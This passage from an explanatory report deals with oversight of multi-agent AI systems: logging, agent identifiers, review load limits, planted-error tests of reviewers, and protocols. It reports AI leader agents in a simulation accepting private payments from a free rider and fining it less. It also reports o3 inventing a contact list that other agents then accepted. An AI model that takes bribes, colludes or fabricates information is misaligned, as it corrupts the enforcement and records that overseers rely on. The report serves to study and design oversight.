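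One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others. Fined points left the game, so each fine also reduced the group's total earnings. In some games, players could also offer the leader private payments. In others, a scripted free rider contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. All the agents were told to maximise their own earnings, and some leaders were also told to maximise the group's, or to put the group first.

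Half the games had disclosure, meaning all players saw everyone's past contributions, the offers to the leader, whether the leader accepted them, and the fines. The table gives the group's average earnings per round in the games with the scripted free rider.

| Model and leader's instructions | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 72.2 | 61.2 | −15.2% |
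| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group earnings | 66.7 | 58.5 | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 74.7 | 72.1 | −3.5% (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 60.7 | 58.0 | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group earnings | 60.2 | 56.5 | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 61.5 | 56.2 | −8.6% |

The percentages understate the harm because five players who contributed nothing and paid no fines would still earn 50 points. In the top row, disclosure eliminated about half of the group's gain from cooperating above that baseline.

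With GPT-5.6 Luna, the likely reason is that the record showed players a way to cheat that worked. When payments were allowed but hidden, leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fined players who contributed nothing 7.7 points on average, but only 1.8 if they had offered a payment. Once other players could see a free rider pay one point and receive a small fine, they offered these leaders more, and average contributions fell by half.

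Claude Haiku 5.5 players hardly ever offered payments, yet their groups also earned less. Baltaji and Varshney think merely seeing a free rider discouraged the others, even when the leader punished it. Heavy fines probably added to the losses. In one condition the players contributed about as much as before, but the group still earned less.

Disclosure was harmful in only some settings. In games with payments but no scripted free rider, it lowered earnings significantly in one of six comparisons, raised them in one and made no clear difference in four. Where private payments were impossible, average earnings were slightly higher with disclosure in four of the six. Disclosure seems to be harmful when it shows agents misconduct that the enforcer can't or won't stop.

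The simulation can't establish how often this would happen among working agents, because the groups were small, the free rider never changed its behaviour, and nobody could replace a bad leader. Disclosure revealed both the players' conduct and the leader's decisions, so Baltaji and Varshney could not tell which caused the harm. They suggest testing selective disclosure. Most importantly, no person read the record, and a human overseer could have removed a leader that took bribes. The result is a reason to be careful about showing monitoring data to the agents under supervision, but not a reason to withhold it from human overseers.

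### Checking the reviewer

The best argument for automated review is that it checks the five-thousandth request as carefully as the first. People seem to become less careful as requests pile up, judging by Anthropic's test of human approvers. Most machine traffic would otherwise go unread, so even a mediocre automated reviewer is often an improvement. But people then depend on it and need a way to find out when it fails.

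Planting known faults can test AI reviewers as it does human ones. If an AI reviewer catches 89 per cent of 400 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably within three percentage points of that figure, whether it handles a thousand messages a day or a billion. But the test covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

To find what the reviewer missed, people have to read a random sample of what it let through, and this gets harder as the reviewer improves. The filter in the million-agent network caught 90 per cent of bad messages, so about one in 100,000 of the messages it passed was bad. People would need to read about 300,000 of these for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad message. That would take 250 reader-days, compared with 25 without the filter. A large organisation could do this now and then, but a small one probably couldn't.

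Gorbett and colleagues offer a cheaper test that needs no human labels. They ask a model separately about two statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An auditor could similarly ask a reviewer whether the figure of 3,400 is the applicant's monthly income, and later whether it is his yearly income. The auditor could use software to ask huge numbers of such questions. However, the test reveals only contradictions, so a reviewer that always reads the figure as yearly would pass even if it is monthly.

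All these checks need repeating. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. When a company updates its agents or its reviewer, the old error rates may no longer apply. If it moves both to the same new model, they may start to make the same mistakes. The people doing the checking need the original logs, because comparing one model's summary with another's shows only whether the two models agree.

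## Engineering designs for keeping agent activity reviewable

People can go back to the original logs only if someone built the system to keep and connect them. Who can build it that way depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation runs every agent. In the second, several organisations follow common rules that they negotiate or accept from a platform. In the third, agents interact on open networks without a central authority.

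An organisation loses records and powers as it moves along this scale:

| | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs it can read | All | Its own, plus whatever the rules oblige others to supply | Its own |
| Who is behind an agent | Known | Checkable if members share an identity system | Often unknown |
| Agents it can stop | All | Its own, though a platform may suspend others | Its own |
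| Undoing an action | Possible if it kept a copy | Needs a partner's help or a dispute procedure | Often nobody to ask |
| Testing the whole system | Possible in a closed copy | Only jointly | Only against imitations of other agents |

A company can change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers becomes a system with outside agents as soon as a customer sends an agent to it. Changing tier deliberately is also easy. Microsoft (2026) tells developers that they can open an internal agent to outside partners with a few lines of hosting code and no rewrite.

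### Identifying agents and connecting their logs

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows which agent took them. Chan and colleagues point out that its designer must decide which actions carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An investigator needs a label that identifies the particular agent. If a bank runs forty copies of its intake agent under one shared account, the log can show that "intake" changed a file, but not which copy did it or on whose instructions.

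Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to a named person who is responsible for its configuration and behaviour. They consider the technology mature. Within one company, the work is mostly adding agents to the system that already manages staff accounts.

The log should contain each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate results and relevant context. AIUC-1, a standard for companies' AI agents, requires this. If all the entries for one credit application also share a case number, widely used tracing software can show its history as a tree of which step called which.

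A map of who sent what to whom covers many cases at once. It might show that one income-checking agent supplies data to every scoring agent, so a fault in it would affect every applicant. Reid and colleagues propose such maps for overseers, and DRCF thinks mapping systems could help establish responsibility. Neither tests whether overseers make better decisions with a map.

A map of messages alone can also miss how agents influence one another. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A map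 would have to include who created and opened each file to show how this happened. A tag on the file naming its creator and source would also have helped, though Reid and colleagues admit that none of their remedies is a clean fix.

### Matching the agents' activity to the reviewers

Even with better records, reviewers have limited time to read them. Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

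Suppose a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day, and the bank has three reviewers. Each reviews for six hours a day and needs four minutes per request, so each could handle 90 requests. The bank sets the limit at 75 per reviewer, because waits lengthen sharply as a team approaches full capacity. It requires human approval only when an action is hard to reverse or sends data outside the company. Such actions are 1 per cent of the total, or 200 requests a day, which is within the team's limit of 225.

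If the agents' activity doubled, reviewers would receive 400 requests. Without a limit, they could clear them only by cutting each review to 2.7 minutes, and the approval records would look normal. With the limit, 175 requests would be left over on the first day, and a manager would have to deal with the shortage. The limit is therefore useful even if nobody knows exactly how long a proper review takes. Reid and colleagues only propose the limit and report no trials.

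Sorting requests by harm and reversibility is already common, and some browser agents ask for approval only before logins and payments. But the same action can need approval in some cases and not in others. Deleting a database is reversible if a recent backup exists and disastrous if it doesn't, so the sorting software has to check for one. People should also review a sample of the actions that the software approves automatically.

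Delays give someone a chance to intervene before an action takes effect. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during the negotiations. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel. Checking the limit again at the moment of purchase would prevent the mistake without a delay, which seems better wherever software can do the checking.

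Waiting is more useful when only a person would recognise the problem, but it helps only if that person gets an alert and looks. The delays also add up, so an agent that must wait an hour before each of five irreversible steps takes five hours longer to finish its task. Mandatory delays for agents are mostly a proposal.

A rate limit caps how much damage an agent can do before someone stops it:

greatest damage = permitted actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

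If a rate limit lets an agent delete ten emails a minute and its owner needs 15 minutes to reach the computer, she loses at most 150. But if the agent can start 20 helpers, each with its own limit of ten a minute, the helpers could delete another 3,000. The limit therefore has to cover an agent and its helpers together. Rate limits are widely used. Moltbook's limit on new agents sharply cut their activity, though that is little evidence of how much harm it prevented.

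Reviewers also need the authority and the means to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its changes. Helpers can keep running after the main agent has stopped, so Reid and colleagues want the stop command to reach them too, and every helper to expire after a set time. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agent products at the end of 2025, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once, which gives a reviewer good reason to hesitate. The Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers relied on public information and did not test the products.

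Undoing is more limited than stopping. A company can restore its own files from a saved copy, but it can't unsend an email.

### Testing whether reviewers notice

To find out whether oversight works, Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors or replays of near misses into reviewers' ordinary work, then comparing the results with what people catch when they have enough time. X-ray screening already uses planted threats, and Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester in its study of approvals. For staff who supervise agents every day, regular planting is still mainly a recommendation.

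The bank's three reviewers handle about 4,000 requests in a month of 20 working days. Suppose the bank adds 200 faulty ones, ten a day, and the reviewers catch 130 of them, or 65 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.066

The true detection rate for errors like these is therefore probably between 58 and 72 per cent. If the reviewers also caught 26 real errors that month, there were probably about 40 in total, and about 14 got through. This estimate assumes the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

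Suppose the same reviewers catch 85 per cent of a comparable set of 200 errors when they have no time pressure. The 20-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank could expect to close much of the gap by reducing the reviewers' workload. To catch the remaining 15 per cent, it would need to improve the information on the screen, the training or the automatic checks.

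An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness with one kind of error. Perhaps 20 of the 200 planted errors were monthly incomes read as yearly ones, and the reviewers caught only four. That is 20 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. To halve that margin of error, the bank would have to plant about four times as many errors of this kind. It must also make sure that approving a planted request has no effect.

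Planted errors measure whether reviewers notice a problem, but not whether they understand what happened. To test understanding, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a completed case and asking them to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The organisation would record how accurate the answers are, how long they take, which handoffs the reviewers miss and how confident they feel. This test, too, is only a proposal. In the credit card case, a correct answer would identify the step where a month became a year. If experienced reviewers can't find that step with the complete log, the bank should redesign the log before blaming them.

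### One handoff between two companies

Agents that write to each other in ordinary sentences leave out details, which the receiving agent may then guess. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney and doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had come on a fixed form, the booking agent would have found the airport field empty and asked. A study they cite attributes roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents.

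This is how the bank could record the moment when it sends the applicant's income to the scoring firm:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 48213, the same at all five organisations |
| Step | 5, using the result of step 3 |
| Time sent | 14:02:11.480 UTC |
| Sender | Bank intake agent, copy 17; responsible: head of card applications |
| Receiver | Scoring agent, copy 4; responsible: head of credit models |
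| Task | Calculate a score for a credit card application |
| Authority | Applicant's request at 13:58; scoring only; expires in 24 hours |
| Income | Amount 3,400; currency euro; period month; after tax |
| Source of income | Income-checking firm, from three payslips; unchanged by the bank |
| Receiver's reading | €40,800 a year after tax |
| Can it be undone? | The score can; sending the data cannot |
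| Summary for a reviewer | "Bank sends monthly net income of €3,400 for scoring." |
| Signatures | Bank for what it sent; scoring firm for its reading |

The case number and step connect the five logs, and the names give an investigator someone to call. Separate fields for the currency, period and tax remove the ambiguity that caused the refusal. The members of a shared system also need to agree on what each field means.

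Having the receiver send back its reading of the data protects against any remaining differences in meaning. In the original failure, the scoring agent would have returned "€3,400 a year", and the bank's software could have compared this with the "month" it had sent and stopped the case before the scoring firm calculated a score. This check requires one extra message. It would not help if the income-checking firm had entered the wrong period, but a reviewer could follow the source field back to the payslips.

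Software should build the summary from the other fields with a fixed template. If an agent writes it freely, reviewers may read a fluent sentence that doesn't match the data.

The record combines the basic log entry from the earlier five-firm example with several suggestions by Reid and colleagues. Some customer-facing systems already use one part, structured forms passed between agents, but another part, the receiver's reading, is only a proposal.

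### What the protocols of 2026 can carry

Two protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages, have spread widely. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index supported MCP and six supported A2A.

Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace number, similar to a shared case number, from one system to the next. An engineer can then follow a request from the original application to the tool, and on to whatever the tool calls, as a single tree. Several software development kits were already doing this. But the trace number helps an investigator only if every firm keeps its log entries and shares them.

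A2A is better suited to identifying the other party. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do, and other agents read the card before they delegate a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A's first stable version appeared in March 2026 and added signed cards. A signature lets the reader check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether its contents are true. The agent cards that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 were fuller documents that could include test results, past incidents and the people responsible.

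The new version also lets a company list all tasks that share a context number, but only those it has permission to see, according to Agentic AI Foundation material. The bank could therefore retrieve its exchanges with the scoring firm but not the firm's exchanges with a subcontractor. A2A also does not describe what the other agent does inside its own process, which is where the scoring agent misread the income.

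Adoption has been quick. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports production use within the first year. These figures show that companies want their agents to work together, but not how many companies sign their cards or keep records that an investigator could use, or whether reviewers catch more errors.

Formal standards are taking longer to develop. Nannini and colleagues list a separate international standard on logging for AI systems, which was still a draft in early 2026. The European standards bodies were aiming to complete their most delayed drafts by the end of 2026.

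### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

The handoff record contains an applicant's pay and a list of the companies that handled it. If five firms keep full copies, the data can leak from five places. British regulators remind companies that data protection law allows them to use only the personal data they need, and the DRCF applies this to agents too.

Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that providers of language models sold businesses arrangements with no logging, although Google's version still kept records for 72 hours. Software can monitor such a service in real time without storing anything, but without records nobody can reconstruct a failure afterward.

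Agents can reduce this conflict by passing placeholders instead of names and account numbers, while separate software inserts the real values only for a recipient with permission. The scoring agent, for example, needs the applicant's income but not their name. Chan and colleagues also suggest giving most users of a log only totals or records without names, and releasing identifiable records for a specific investigation.

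Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they may seem, because the scoring firm can confirm that it read the income as €40,800 a year without revealing how its model weighs income. A complete map is more sensitive because it could show competitors which suppliers the bank uses and how many applications it receives.

One answer is for each firm to keep and sign its own part of the log. Reid and colleagues propose connecting these parts through a shared identity system, so that an investigator can request the contents for one case. Signing keeps a firm from quietly changing its account after a complaint but, as they note, doesn't prove that an action happened. The stock market's audit trail shows that linked records are feasible at great volume, but a regulator could compel every broker in that market to report.

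Storage is cheap if the records are short. At one kilobyte each, handoff records for the hypothetical million-agent network would take up 1.44 terabytes a day, or about 260 terabytes in six months. Keeping everything each agent had in view, at 80 kilobytes per message, would take about 21,000 terabytes over the same period. A reasonable policy would be to keep the short record for every handoff, and the full context only for irreversible actions and a random sample of the rest.

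DRCF reports that industry respondents considered it impractical to monitor every step of a multi-agent decision and wanted oversight to focus on outputs and outcomes. They are right that people can't watch every step, but companies still need to store the steps nobody watches. An investigator who had only the outcome would know only that the applicant was refused. DRCF also mentions future "transparency agents" that would monitor transactions between systems and maintain an audit trail. Those agents would need access to the same records, and someone would have to check their work.

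### Open networks and rivals who do not comply

On an open network, the bank may not know who sent it an application, because no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Websites can get free certificates from a service called Let's Encrypt, but Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents. Even in a good identity system, withdrawing an identity would be hard, because nobody has a list of everyone who might rely on it. Identities that expire quickly avoid this problem, but they work badly for agents that run for months.

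Partial solutions exist where one company controls a necessary service. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so a website could confirm where they came from.

Chan and colleagues point out that people can avoid these measures by downloading an agent and running it on their own hardware, without a provider to attach an identifier or keep a log. Cloud companies might notice a very large operation but not a small one. An agent can also pretend to be a person, or register many identities that vouch for one another. The bank could refuse all unidentified agents, but it would then turn away honest customers too.

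An operator still has its own logs, rate limits and stop button, and it can restrict what its agent may do for a stranger. But it can't halt a fault that is spreading through other people's agents. Reid and colleagues find no body that could coordinate a halt across platforms, and they think it is unclear whether an operator who triggered one would have legal protection.

Competition makes some designs harder to sustain. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents draw on a shared resource, organisations that restrain their agents lose out to those that don't. The same reasoning applies to delays. If one bank waits a day to complete a transaction and its rival takes a second, many customers will choose the rival. Good logs and limits on deletions help a bank find faults and protect its own data, so it has reason to adopt them anyway. But it probably won't adopt long delays, or keep readable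 records for other firms' benefit, unless a rule binds its competitors too.
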